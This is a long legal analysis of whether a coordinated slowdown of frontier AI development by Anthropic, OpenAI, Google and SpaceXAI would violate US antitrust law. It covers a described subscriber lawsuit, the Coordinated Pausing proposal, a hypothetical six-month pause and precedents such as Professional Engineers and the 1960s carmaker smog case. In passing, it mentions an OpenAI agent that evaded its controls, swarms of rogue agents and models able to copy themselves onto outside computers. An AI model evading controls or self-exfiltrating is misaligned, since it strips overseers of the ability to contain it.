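Lower courts call the additional facts "plus factors". They include conduct that would hurt a company unless its rivals did the same, private communications between executives, and a sudden change of practice by several companies at once. The federal appeals court for California and other western states applies them fairly strictly. In *In re Musical Instruments* (2015), it rejected a claim that guitar makers had conspired over advertised prices while attending trade association meetings. Each maker had its own reasons for giving in to pressure from the same large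 retailer, and the court did not think that attending meetings where people advocated a strategy showed agreement to it.

Plaintiffs relying on public remarks have got further in two cases against airlines. In October 2008 AirTran's chief executive told investors that the airline did not charge for a first checked bag, mainly because Delta, its largest competitor in Atlanta, did not. When an analyst asked whether AirTran would follow if Delta started charging, the chief executive said it would "strongly consider it". Delta announced a fee about two weeks later, and AirTran followed within days. A judge let the passengers' lawsuit go ahead in 2010, but the airlines eventually won because the evidence was as consistent with separate decisions as with an agreement.

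The other case is a closer parallel because it concerned output. Passengers claimed that American, Delta, Southwest and United had agreed to limit the number of seats they offered, and relied partly on executives' public praise for "capacity discipline". In 2016 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. American and Southwest later settled for a total of $60 million, without a finding that they had broken the law.

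### Invitations to collude

A company can face legal action for a proposal that no competitor accepts, but not under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which requires an agreement. In 1982 Robert Crandall, the president of American Airlines, telephoned the head of Braniff, told him to raise his fares by 20%, and promised to raise American's the next morning. The Braniff executive taped the call and refused. Because there was no agreement to prosecute, the Justice Department had to accuse American of attempted monopolisation instead.

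The FTC treats an invitation to collude as an unfair method of competition under Section 5, even if the invitation is public and no rival accepts it. Valassis, one of two companies that published coupon inserts for American newspapers, made such an invitation on an investor call in 2004. Its chief executive said Valassis would stop fighting for lost market share and raise its prices, but would resume the price war if the other publisher, News America, went after its customers. News America did not accept. Valassis settled with the FTC in 2006, so no court ruled on the FTC's theory.

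In its June statement, Anthropic similarly told competitors what it expected to do if they did the same. But Valassis gave its rival precise terms and had little to gain except higher prices. Anthropic specified no date or level of capability, and the verification it wanted did not yet exist. It was also writing about a danger to the public, so the FTC would face a serious free speech defence.

An FTC case on the June statement alone would therefore be weak. Its consequences would also be limited, because the agency would normally seek an order against repeating the invitation, and customers cannot sue under Section 5. A private plaintiff must prove an agreement, and the subscribers' lawyers could cite the events of September as some evidence of one.

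### The essay of 12 September and the replies

Amodei had two main reasons for publishing *We Must Pace the Frontier* when he did, according to Holland & Knight. AI systems were accelerating the development of their successors faster than safety research could keep up, and the Hugging Face attack had persuaded him that existing safeguards were inadequate. He warned that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. His proposal had three steps:

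1. Each frontier developer would give independent evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access to its systems that employees have. The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents as they happened and assess whether models behaved as intended. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks.
2. Developers in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to development.
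3. Democratic and non-democratic governments would agree on pacing internationally, with inspections to check compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, but the second step requires competitors to coordinate. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging, and will require government support", and he mentioned government mediation and antitrust waivers in a footnote. Officials would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Huamani quotes him, but would not have to attend the companies' discussions.

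Altman replied the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Huamani reports that Hassabis also publicly agreed.

Two days later Altman added that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not "need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting work. The next day OpenAI's Chris Lehane confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

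### Buist v. Anthropic

Four subscribers sued in a federal court in California on 18 September, six days after the essay. They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial, and hope to represent paying users of the four companies' chatbots nationwide.

The plaintiffs allege an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", in which Amodei made the offer, his rivals accepted it, and OpenAI then confirmed the deal. Stan notes that they cite no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes, only executives' public statements and press reports. Antitrust plaintiffs often have plenty of parallel conduct and few communications to explain it. This case is unusual because the plaintiffs had the communications but had seen very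 little slowing down when they filed.

The subscribers who are suing object to competitors who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News. They do not claim that the companies are inventing their safety concerns. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, thinks AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety.

#### The offer

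Like the Texas cinema manager's letter, Amodei's essay reached all the main competitors at once, and each knew that the others would read it. But the manager asked for a minimum price of 25 cents, and a distributor could start complying the next day. Amodei proposed no capability level, amount of computing power or date for his rivals to accept. He also wrote that some of this coordination would need government support. It is therefore reasonable to read the second step as a plan for later rather than an immediate offer.

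Vagueness alone would not defeat the claim. Competitors who agree to raise prices break the law even if they have not settled how much to charge, and the airlines' "capacity discipline" was also imprecise. The subscribers could argue that the companies agreed that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce" and left the details until later. But each company would then decide for itself how much to slow down, and a court may conclude that the four executives merely held the same opinion.

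Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause effective would also help to prove an agreement. He lists commitment, notification, verification and consequences for companies that defect. The September statements contain few of these. That helps the companies in court, but it also means nobody could have relied on the statements to produce a slowdown.

#### The acceptance

OpenAI most clearly accepted embedded evaluators, the part of the plan that restricts pace least. An evaluator working at OpenAI could read internal records and report a dangerous incident, but OpenAI would still decide when to train and release its models. The arrangement might cause some delay, since answering an evaluator's questions takes staff time and a bad report could embarrass the company into postponing a release. But outside testing has always involved this kind of delay. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic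 agreed to evaluators, the subscribers would still have to show that the companies also agreed to go slower.

If the same evaluator works at several companies, it could also pass information between them. Interstate's manager got eight distributors to act alike, although nobody could prove that they had spoken to each other. If METR told OpenAI that Google was about to delay a model, and then told Google how OpenAI reacted, it could unintentionally help the two companies coordinate in a similar way. Strict confidentiality rules would prevent most of this.

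Altman's statement that "we need to pace the frontier" is better evidence for the subscribers, because it is about pace and comes from a direct competitor. It could still be an opinion about what the industry or the government ought to do. Musk's reply is even less clear, because he might have meant that Amodei was right about the danger, the evaluators or the whole plan. Lehane also did not mention SpaceXAI when he described the talks, so the case against Musk's company looks like the weakest of the four.

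#### The confirmation

Lehane's remark shows that three competitors had been talking for weeks before the lawsuit, and probably before the essay. This gave them an opportunity to agree on pace, but courts want some evidence that competitors used it. There is an innocent explanation for the talks, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning their standards authority at about the same time.

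The subscribers trace the coordination to July, when employees of the companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Their signatures are weak evidence of an agreement between the companies, since the signatories were asking the government for help. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a blog post credited to ChatGPT-5.6, mentions a more serious allegation that a working group of the companies had existed since July. The subscribers would have a much stronger case if they could show that the group discussed release dates or limits on training, but evidence that it discussed biological risk tests would not help them much.

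According to Stan, the subscribers also argue that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk. They say Amodei's request for a waiver shows he understood his plan as coordination, and Altman's refusal to wait for an exemption shows he intended to proceed regardless. The argument about Amodei seems unfair. Careful companies ask whether something is legal before they do it, and they would ask less often if courts treated asking as an admission.

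Altman's words are also milder in context. His full sentence, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, was about beginning "the work of providing this confidence", apparently public confidence that frontier AI is safe. A company can lawfully do much of that work, including by letting in evaluators. But a jury might read the two remarks together less charitably, because one executive had said that some of the coordination needed a waiver and the other said that OpenAI would start without one.

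#### The effect on subscribers

An agreement could violate Section 1 before any company slowed down, but subscribers can recover damages only for an actual loss. Slower improvement would be a real loss if it happened, but someone who pays $20 a month would have to prove which improvements are late, how late they are and what they would have been worth. The subscribers sued less than a week after the exchange of public statements they were complaining about. An injunction is a more realistic goal because it requires only a threatened loss.

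Later events may help them. OpenAI's second pause came within two weeks of the essay, and Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining became public in November. OpenAI can point to the agent that evaded its controls, which would have been a reason to stop even without Amodei's essay.

Anthropic's delay may be harder to explain. The company had argued in June that a developer that pauses alone merely loses its lead, so the subscribers' lawyers will want to know why it delayed anyway and whether it expected OpenAI or Google to do the same. Conduct that makes sense only if competitors join in is a classic plus factor. Anthropic could answer that it was willing to lose six weeks on its own for a safer model, and that a short delay would hurt it less than a long one. Messages from the time would show which explanation is true.

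In a separate lawsuit against Microsoft, ChatGPT subscribers had better evidence of harm than the *Buist* plaintiffs, who have no comparable before-and-after evidence yet. The subscribers claimed that Microsoft had used a contract to restrict OpenAI's purchases of computing power and that this inflated the price of ChatGPT. The service improved when the companies changed the contract, which the subscribers called a "powerful natural experiment", according to *Antitrust Lawsuit Claims Microsoft Has Artificially Inflated ChatGPT Prices*. A California federal judge nevertheless dismissed their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. That lawsuit is only a rough guide to *Buist* because it was about a contract with a supplier rather than an alleged pact among four rivals.

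#### Petitioning and the next stage

The companies could also argue that the essay and the replies were part of an effort to influence the government. Petitioning immunity protects Amodei's request for a waiver, but not a proposal in the same essay that competitors coordinate. Denying that they agreed on anything is probably a stronger defense than claiming that the law protects an agreement.

As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on whether the subscribers have described an agreement. The reported disputes have been about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other companies and to invoke arbitration, which often forces customers to bring small claims one by one. The subscribers opposed both moves on 27 October, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026). Mathur-Ashton reported that in November the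 judge refused to let the company separate itself from the case.

If the companies move to dismiss the complaint, the judge will have to decide whether it alleges more than the one in *Twombly* did. It describes more communication between rivals, including an explicit proposal to coordinate and confirmed private talks, but less parallel conduct. It cites no public statement in which OpenAI, Google or SpaceXAI commits to a slower pace. The claims against Anthropic and OpenAI have a reasonable chance of surviving, but a judge who insists on a specific promise about pace could dismiss the whole complaint.

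If their complaint survived a motion to dismiss, the subscribers could search the companies' emails, meeting notes and release schedules for evidence of a promise between the companies. The companies would then face a long and expensive case even if they had promised each other nothing. Passengers first sued Delta and AirTran over baggage fees in 2009, and the airlines did not win their final appeal until 2018.

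## A private agreement to slow down

Section 1 forbids only unreasonable restraints of trade. If the subscribers in *Buist v. Anthropic* prove that the companies agreed with one another to slow down, the court must still decide whether that agreement was unreasonable. No American court appears to have ruled on an agreement to pause AI development, so the closest guidance comes from cases about engineers, railroads, college sports and credit cards.

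### Coordinated Pausing

The most detailed plan for such an agreement is "Coordinated Pausing", a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Their pause would begin when a test finds a dangerous capability, rather than on a date chosen in advance. Felstead summarises the scheme in five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
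3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume work only if they reach certain safety thresholds.

The second step resembles the promise companies made in Seoul. The third goes much further by requiring a developer to stop work after a competitor's model fails.

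Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which Felstead ranks by legal risk.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, if each company really decides for itself |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | High; a court may well apply the per se rule |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them when a model fails | Somewhat lower, with an arguable case for the rule of reason |
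| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None for obeying it |

Felstead thinks that an independent auditor and objective tests would help the developers argue for the rule of reason, but he recognises that one company's failure would still suppress another's output. The separate contracts may not help much either. The film distributors in *Interstate Circuit* each dealt with the same cinema manager, and the Supreme Court still found an agreement among them. Developers that sign identical contracts with one auditor, knowing their rivals have done the same, would be in a similar position.

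### A hypothetical six-month pause

Suppose three American laboratories, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have 50 million subscribers between them, who each pay $20 a month. The laboratories sign a contract under which an independent auditor tests every new model for the ability to copy itself onto outside computers. If the auditor finds that any model can do this, all three must stop, for six months, any training run that uses more computing power than the biggest they have completed so far.

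The laboratories may continue to sell their existing models and train smaller ones. They must tell each other about a failure within a day and let the auditor inspect their data-centre records. A laboratory that cheats owes the others $500 million.

Alder's new model fails on 1 March. All three laboratories stop until 1 September, although Birch's and Cedar's models passed. A Birch subscriber then sues.

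### The argument for the per se rule

The subscriber's lawyers would argue that a pause limits output, that courts condemn agreements between rivals to limit output without hearing a justification, and that good motives make no difference. If a court accepts all three arguments, the laboratories cannot use the failed test as a defense and will lose.

#### Whether a pause limits output

The laboratories could argue that their contract does not limit sales. They might even serve more customers during the pause by using idle training chips to run their existing models. In *Ohio v. American Express Co.* (2018), the Supreme Court described the per se rule as covering restraints that "always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output". A limit on training does not obviously have that effect.

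This defence is probably too narrow. Subscribers pay for a service that they expect to improve, and the contract exists to delay one kind of improvement. Holland & Knight treats limits on quality and pace, as well as quantity, as possible output restrictions. According to Clubic, Roger Alford, a law professor and former deputy head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, has warned the AI companies about quality fixing, a related offence in which competitors agree not to improve their products. His example was an agreement not to deploy safety measures, but a promise not to train a better model also fits that definition.

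Clubic reports a bolder objection from David Lawrence, the division's former policy director, who argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophic risk increase output and promote competition. He presumably reasons that a disaster would destroy far more output than a pause would delay.

In the hypothetical, the subscribers pay $12 billion a year. Suppose a disaster would shut the industry down for two years, depriving them of $24 billion worth of service, and the pause would cost them $300 million in delayed improvements. The pause would then increase expected output if it reduced the probability of the disaster by more than 1.25 percentage points ($300 million divided by $24 billion). Many AI researchers would find a reduction of that size plausible, and many would not. Nobody can measure it reliably, and the per se rule is meant to spare courts from trials on such questions.

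Lawrence's argument also resembles one that the Supreme Court rejected in *United States v. Trans-Missouri Freight Association* (1897). Railroads had agreed on freight rates and claimed that unrestrained competition would ruin them and worsen service to the public. They too wanted less competition now to have more output later. The laboratories would have a better reason than the railroads, which feared bankruptcy, because a rogue AI could do physical harm. But the laboratories would still be asking a court to trust competitors to decide how much competition their industry can survive.

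#### Whether courts always condemn output limits

Courts sometimes consider a justification even for an obvious output restriction. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the association that runs American college sports had limited the number of football games its members could televise. The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because teams have to agree on some rules before they can play each other, but it still held the television limits illegal.

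That exception does not fit the laboratories very well, because all three were selling frontier models before they signed anything. They could answer that a *safe* frontier model is a different product, and that nobody can make one without a common stopping rule. They would need to prove this, because they now claim to make safe models without such a rule.

Felstead reads *Board of Regents* as also allowing the rule of reason when courts have little experience with a type of arrangement. This would help the laboratories, but the Court said in that case that it did not base its decision on lack of experience. Two years earlier, in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society*, it had applied the per se rule to doctors who agreed on maximum fees, even though judges had little antitrust experience with health care. The laboratories therefore cannot rely only on AI being a new industry. They would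 have to show that a pause after a failed test is a new kind of agreement, which is a more reasonable claim.

The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argues in comments to the federal antitrust agencies that the main question is whether a collaboration is likely to reduce consumer welfare, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation, rather than whether competitors have coordinated "in some formal sense". This approach would help laboratories that test models together, but not necessarily those that pause, because they would be deliberately suppressing one kind of innovation.

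#### Whether good motives matter

An agreement that falls under the per se rule is illegal even if the parties had good motives. In *United States v. Aiyer* (2022), a federal appeals court upheld a currency trader's conviction for conspiring to fix prices and rig bids. It held that considering the supposed competitive benefits of the price fixing "would have been legal error". The striking lawyers' social justifications in *Trial Lawyers* also failed.

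Motive may still influence which legal test the court chooses. In *Chicago Board of Trade v. United States* (1918), Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that good intentions do not make a harmful restraint legal, but that knowing the parties' intent can help a court interpret the facts and predict the consequences. The laboratories could use the failed test and the independent auditor to show that they were responding to a specific danger, since a cartel would have little reason to wait for a model to fail.

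A court that looked mainly at the form of the contract would probably hold this pause illegal per se. The laboratories would have a better chance of avoiding that result if the pause were part of a larger project.

### A pause as an ancillary restraint

An ancillary restraint is a limit on competition that a lawful joint project reasonably needs, and courts judge it under the rule of reason. The idea is much older than the Sherman Act. In *Mitchel v. Reynolds* (1711), an English court upheld a baker's promise not to compete, for a limited period and within a limited area, with the man who had taken over his bakery. Without that promise, the baker could have opened another shop nearby and taken his old customers.

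A more recent example is *Polk Bros. v. Forest City* (1985), which involved two American retailers that shared a new building. One sold appliances and the other building supplies, and each promised not to sell the other's main products. The appeals court applied the rule of reason because neither retailer wanted to help build a store for a direct competitor. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that this was the normal approach when "cooperation contributes to productivity through integration of efforts".

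Lawrence says this doctrine protects agreements that prevent a catastrophic risk. However, the hypothetical contract as written includes no joint work and only lists what the laboratories may not do.

Suppose each laboratory also lends 50 researchers to a joint team. The team will find out why Alder's model could copy itself, and it will design a safeguard for all three companies. The team raises little legal concern, but the laboratories must explain why its work requires a pause. They could say that Birch would recall its researchers if Cedar used the time to train a larger model, and that the safeguard might not work on models trained in the meantime.

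The subscriber would reply that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without stopping any training. She would also object to the fixed period, because if the team finishes its safeguard in May, the project no longer needs the pause from June through August.

Alaga and Schuett's scheme is better designed in this respect because it covers models similar to the one that failed and lets work resume once developers reach the safety thresholds. Its ban on publishing related research would need a separate justification, perhaps that the details could help someone misuse the capability.

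If the pause fit the ancillary restraints doctrine perfectly, the laboratories could defend it under the rule of reason, but a court could still find it unlawful. The federal joint research statute probably would not guarantee them rule-of-reason review, because it generally does not protect restrictions on a member's other research. The doctrine's limits are unsettled enough that the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026) asked the federal agencies to clarify them.

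### Showing harm and benefit

The rule of reason requires the subscriber to first show substantial harm to competition. Under *American Express*, she can do this directly, with evidence of reduced output, higher prices or lower quality. She can also do it indirectly, by proving that the laboratories have market power and offering some evidence that the pause harms competition. Market power is the ability to raise prices profitably by restricting output.

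American Express won its case partly because credit-card transactions had grown by 30% between 2008 and 2013, while its contracts discouraged merchants from steering customers to cheaper cards. The laboratories might similarly show that subscriptions grew during the pause, but that could have happened because more people discovered AI. The subscriber would compare the service she received with the one she would have received without the contract, and she could use the laboratories' postponed training schedules to do so.

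She would also have an easier task than the plaintiffs in *American Express*, who challenged contracts between a card company and merchants. The Supreme Court noted that plaintiffs do not need to define the market as precisely when they challenge an agreement between competitors.

The harm would be smaller if a fourth laboratory, Dogwood, had refused to sign. Subscribers who wanted the latest model could then switch to Dogwood, and the other three would have less market power. But Dogwood might also train a model with the same dangerous capability. A pause that leaves out an important competitor is therefore easier to defend in court and less useful for safety.

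If the subscriber shows harm, the laboratories must show a benefit to competition. Their best argument is probably that customers will buy more AI services if they know a failed test stops everyone. A hospital that is afraid to use Birch's model today might subscribe if it trusted the testing.

The laboratories could claim that the pause makes their product more attractive, and *NCAA v. Alston*, a 2021 case about college athletes, offers some support. The trial judge accepted that certain limits on athletes' pay helped distinguish college sports from professional sports, and that this distinction appealed to fans. The laboratories would need evidence that the pause appeals to customers, and an explanation of why no company could win those customers by being cautious on its own. According to Clubic, Mark Zuckerberg has argued that laboratories already have a strong commercial incentive to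 fix their models, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product.

This argument also leaves out the laboratories' main reason for pausing, which is to prevent harm to everyone, including people who have never used their models.

### The engineers' safety defence

The leading case on public safety as a defence is the Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had 69,000 members, including about 12,000 consulting engineers who worked on bridges, factories and other structures. Its code of ethics prohibited them from discussing prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, so clients had to choose on background and reputation and could not compare bids.

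The society argued that competition on price would tempt engineers to do inferior work and endanger the public. The trial judge held the society's rule illegal without deciding whether competitive bidding had ever made a structure less safe, and the Supreme Court agreed that he did not have to. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the rule of reason, despite its name, considers only a restraint's effect on competition, not every reasonable argument for it.

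Stevens called the society's defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had assumed that competition improves safety as well as price, because buyers can choose among competing offers. A client could decide to pay more for careful work, and an engineer could refuse to quote a price until he understood the job, but the profession could not make those decisions for everybody. An industry that believes it has special reasons to limit competition must ask Congress for an exemption.

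The laboratories would offer a very similar defence, that competition forces each of them to train more capable models before it can control them. Felstead therefore thinks courts are unlikely to accept that competition is too dangerous for a particular industry.

#### Harm to people outside the market

Stevens's reasoning is less convincing for negative externalities, which are harms that fall on people other than the buyer. A client who hires a careless engineer may lose his own building, so he has good reason to pay for safety. A subscriber who chooses the most capable chatbot bears only a tiny part of the harm if the model escapes and disables hospitals on another continent. Competition encourages laboratories to satisfy their subscribers, who may accept more risk than the rest of the world would.

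Felstead concedes that frontier AI may merit different treatment because its risks are catastrophic and widely spread, and would fall mostly on people who are not parties to any transaction. He therefore thinks a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause that begins after a failed test.

The laboratories could also cite *American Express*, in which the Court said approvingly that the company's contracts reduced negative externalities. The externality arose when one shop discouraged customers from using their American Express cards, which made them less likely to use the cards in other shops. But that harm fell on people within the credit-card market, so the Court was not weighing harm to cardholders or merchants against a benefit to people outside that market.

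A bigger obstacle is that Stevens did consider harm to outsiders. He mentioned cars, drugs and aircraft parts, and acknowledged that defective products could seriously harm "the public at large". Bridges also put outsiders at risk, since most people who cross one did not hire its engineer. He still thought that exceptions for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". The laboratories would have to argue, with little precedent, that the scale of an AI catastrophe makes a legal difference.

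Courts have also traditionally refused to offset harm in one market with benefits outside it. Brunell (2018) discusses concerns that *American Express* had weakened this rule but considers the decision quite limited. In *Alston*, the Court considered benefits to sports fans when judging limits on athletes' pay, but the athletes had not objected to that comparison. Even a more flexible rule might not protect an agreement to slow down, because the benefit would normally still have to be to competition in some market, and saving the lives of people who never buy AI services does not obviously qualify.

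In *Alston*, the Court also refused to give the NCAA special treatment merely because it claimed to "serve uniquely important social objectives", as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston* notes. The Court told the defendants to take such requests to Congress, as it had in *Professional Engineers*. The Federalist Society's *NCAA v. Alston and the Future of Antitrust* quotes the Court's refusal to grant "a sort of judicially ordained immunity".

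A judge who believed that the pause had prevented a catastrophe would have strong reasons to look for a way around these cases, and the size and novelty of the danger might provide one. But the laboratories would be unwise to rely on this when signing the contract. They would do better to defend a pause made to fix one specific fault, and show how the repair benefits customers, than to claim that competition in frontier AI is dangerous in general.

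A footnote in *Professional Engineers* leaves a small opening for such an agreement. Stevens noted that courts had upheld some marketing restraints related to product safety as reasonably ancillary to protecting the public, but he limited this to restraints with no anticompetitive effect. His example was a lower-court case about a manufacturer that controlled who could buy its professional hair products. An agreement among the three leading developers would be much harder to justify under that footnote.

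### Less restrictive ways to stop

If the laboratories establish a benefit to competition, the subscriber can still win by showing that the laboratories could reasonably have achieved that benefit in a less restrictive way. In *Alston*, the college sports association complained that the trial judge had required it to use the least restrictive rules possible, but the Supreme Court found no such requirement in her ruling (Alston & Bird, 2021). The association lost because it could have protected the special appeal of college sports while letting athletes receive more education-related benefits.

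The laboratories therefore do not have to prove that six months was exactly the right period. But the subscriber could suggest several much milder arrangements:

- Alder stops work on the model that failed, while Birch and Cedar continue.
- The auditor gives all three laboratories the test results, and each decides what to do.
- All three continue training, but test their models more often.

The laboratories could answer that they all use similar methods, so Birch's next model might have the same fault even though its current one passed. This would justify extra tests, but it would justify stopping only if the tests might reveal the fault too late, perhaps because a model could copy itself during training. The auditor's report would be important evidence on that point.

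The laboratories might also say that Alder would never stop alone, because Birch and Cedar would take its customers. That may be true, but it relies on the argument that competition makes the laboratories unsafe, which the Supreme Court rejected in *Professional Engineers*.

A court that reached this stage might then weigh the remaining harm against the benefit. On the stated facts, the laboratories would probably also lose under the rule of reason, because the fixed period and the limit on every large training run go further than Alder's fault requires. A shorter stop limited to similar models would give them a reasonable chance.

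### What the laboratories could owe

The 50 million subscribers pay $6 billion during the six-month pause. If slower improvement makes the service worth 5% less than it would otherwise have been, they lose $300 million. Treble damages would bring this to $900 million, or $18 for each subscriber, plus their lawyers' fees.

The 5% figure is an assumption. After trebling, damages would be $180 million for a 1% loss and $1.8 billion for a 10% loss. The subscribers might also claim for a longer period, since a model that is six months late in September may delay its successors. Another year of service worth 5% less would add $1.8 billion after trebling. But the subscribers might fail to prove any loss, especially if the postponed models would have had problems of their own.

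A small laboratory could be liable for far more than its market share suggests. Each member of an antitrust conspiracy is liable for the whole amount of damages, less any settlements, and the Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that a defendant cannot make the others contribute. Cedar might have only 5 million of the 50 million subscribers and collect $600 million from them over six months, but it could still face the full $900 million if Alder and Birch had not settled. Cedar's lawyers would have good reason to advise against signing, even if they thought the contract was probably lawful.

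### Why an effective pause is easy to prove

The contract in the hypothetical gives the subscriber almost everything she needs to prove an agreement. The laboratories signed it, so nobody has to infer a promise from parallel conduct. Alder's notice on 1 March explains why its competitors stopped, and the auditor's records show the dates. The $500 million penalty suggests that each laboratory expected the others to lose money by keeping their promises.

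Removing these terms would weaken the pause. Suppose Cedar could secretly train a larger model and gain 2 million extra subscribers for six months. It would earn $240 million, which makes cheating profitable unless Cedar fears the penalty. Without inspections, Alder and Birch might not find out until the new model appeared. If they suspected Cedar was cheating, they might resume training too.

Felstead calls this conflict "the real quagmire". The penalty may also be unenforceable, because courts generally refuse to enforce illegal promises. If Cedar cheated and a court held that the contract violated Section 1, Alder and Birch probably could not collect their $500 million. Cedar would know this when deciding whether to cheat, so the antitrust risk could undermine the pause even if no customer ever sued.

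### Safer designs and what they lose

The laboratories could reduce the legal risk in several ways.

| Design | Why it is safer | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Each laboratory sets its own trigger and decides alone whether to stop | No agreement on pace | Assurance that competitors will stop too |
| A shared auditor reports failures, but no laboratory has to respond | Each keeps control of its own output | A guaranteed pause, even after a serious failure |
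| Only the laboratory whose model failed must stop | Competitors can continue to serve customers | Protection if a competitor's next model has the same fault |
| All three stop work on similar models until a joint team repairs the fault | The pause may qualify as an ancillary restraint | A long or general slowdown |
| A law requires all three to stop | Obeying it does not violate Section 1 | Speed, because legislators must act first |

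The first design, Alaga and Schuett's voluntary pausing, is the safest option that the laboratories can adopt by themselves. It could accomplish more than its critics expect if a laboratory has independent reasons to stop, as OpenAI did in 2026. But a company that fears losing its position would probably resume as soon as it fixed the immediate problem.

An auditor who reports only results would add useful information. If Alder's model failed, Birch could look for the same fault and might decide to stop. The auditor would have to keep each laboratory's plans confidential.

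If only Alder had to stop, Birch would also not have to promise to withhold a model that had passed. Some legal risk would remain, because Alder's customers would still wait longer and the three laboratories would still have agreed on when one of them must stop. Alder's decision would look much more independent if it made its promise only to the auditor and did not require the others to do the same.

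The joint repair project preserves the most of Coordinated Pausing while giving the laboratories a serious legal defence. They could make the pause easier to justify by letting the auditor end it as soon as the safeguard works, and by allowing any laboratory to resume earlier if it can show that its own model lacks the fault. They would still take a substantial risk if they agreed to this without legislation. The defence also applies only while there is a fault to repair, so it might support a pause of a few weeks or months after a failed test, but not the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety research to catch up.

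## How US authorities treated safety and environmental coordination in other industries

American authorities have never ruled on AI pacing, but they have dealt with companies that cooperated on smog, television advertising, coal, car emissions, nuclear accidents and vaccines. They sued over some of these arrangements, dropped an investigation into another, and took no action against others. Inaction is a weaker precedent because it doesn't establish that the conduct was legal.

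### The carmakers and smog

In the early 1950s scientists traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to car exhaust. The American carmakers agreed in 1953 to research the problem together, and in 1955 they signed a contract to share patents and technical data on pollution controls. TIME reported that the federal government had encouraged them to work together.

The arrangement also required each carmaker to get the others' consent before publicising or introducing a new pollution device, as Judge Manuel Real described it in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973). In 1964 S. Smith Griswold, who ran air pollution control for Los Angeles County, complained that the agreement had mainly guaranteed that no manufacturer would "break ranks", according to The Pop History Dig's *Smog Conspiracy*. Ralph Nader, then a little-known lawyer, thought this was an antitrust violation and briefed the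 Justice Department.

A grand jury heard evidence for eighteen months without indicting anyone. In January 1969 the Justice Department filed a civil suit against General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls. The companies had put a $5 to $10 part that fed unburned gases back into the engine on all their cars from the 1963 models, but the department said they could have done so a year earlier and had agreed to wait. They had also called it "technologically impossible" to add exhaust controls to all 1966 models, then added them after outside firms developed similar devices. Chrysler replied that the lawsuit would discourage the cooperation the government wanted.

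The carmakers settled the case in October 1969 without a trial or any admission, over the objections of many states and cities that wanted a judgment they could use to claim damages, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*. The original settlement barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emissions technology, according to ELR's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981).

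The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) relaxed the terms. It allowed the companies to carry out lawful joint research but still barred them from agreeing to delay installing devices or to "otherwise restrain individual decisions as to installation dates". AI developers could follow the same distinction by designing a safeguard together and deciding separately when to introduce it.

The developers would point out that the carmakers delayed a remedy for pollution, whereas they would be delaying the dangerous product itself. That difference would matter to a judge applying the rule of reason, but the judgment has no exception for carmakers that have a good reason to wait. The case also applies directly to some agreements that developers might describe as safety work. If OpenAI invented a monitoring system that catches rogue agents but makes its models slower, and agreed with Google that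 neither would use it until both were ready, the agreement would be very close to what the Justice Department accused the carmakers of doing.

An appeals court rejected the states' and cities' claims for damages, so they asked Judge Real to order the companies to fit pollution controls to cars already on the road. He assumed that the carmakers had agreed to delay the devices, but still dismissed 34 lawsuits. He reasoned that the smog came from selling cars, which the companies did competitively, and that antitrust courts could only restore competition, not clean the air. Antitrust law therefore gave no remedy to people who breathed the smog. The subscribers in *Buist v. Anthropic* are better placed in this respect because they complain about a product they buy.

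### The broadcasters' limits on advertising

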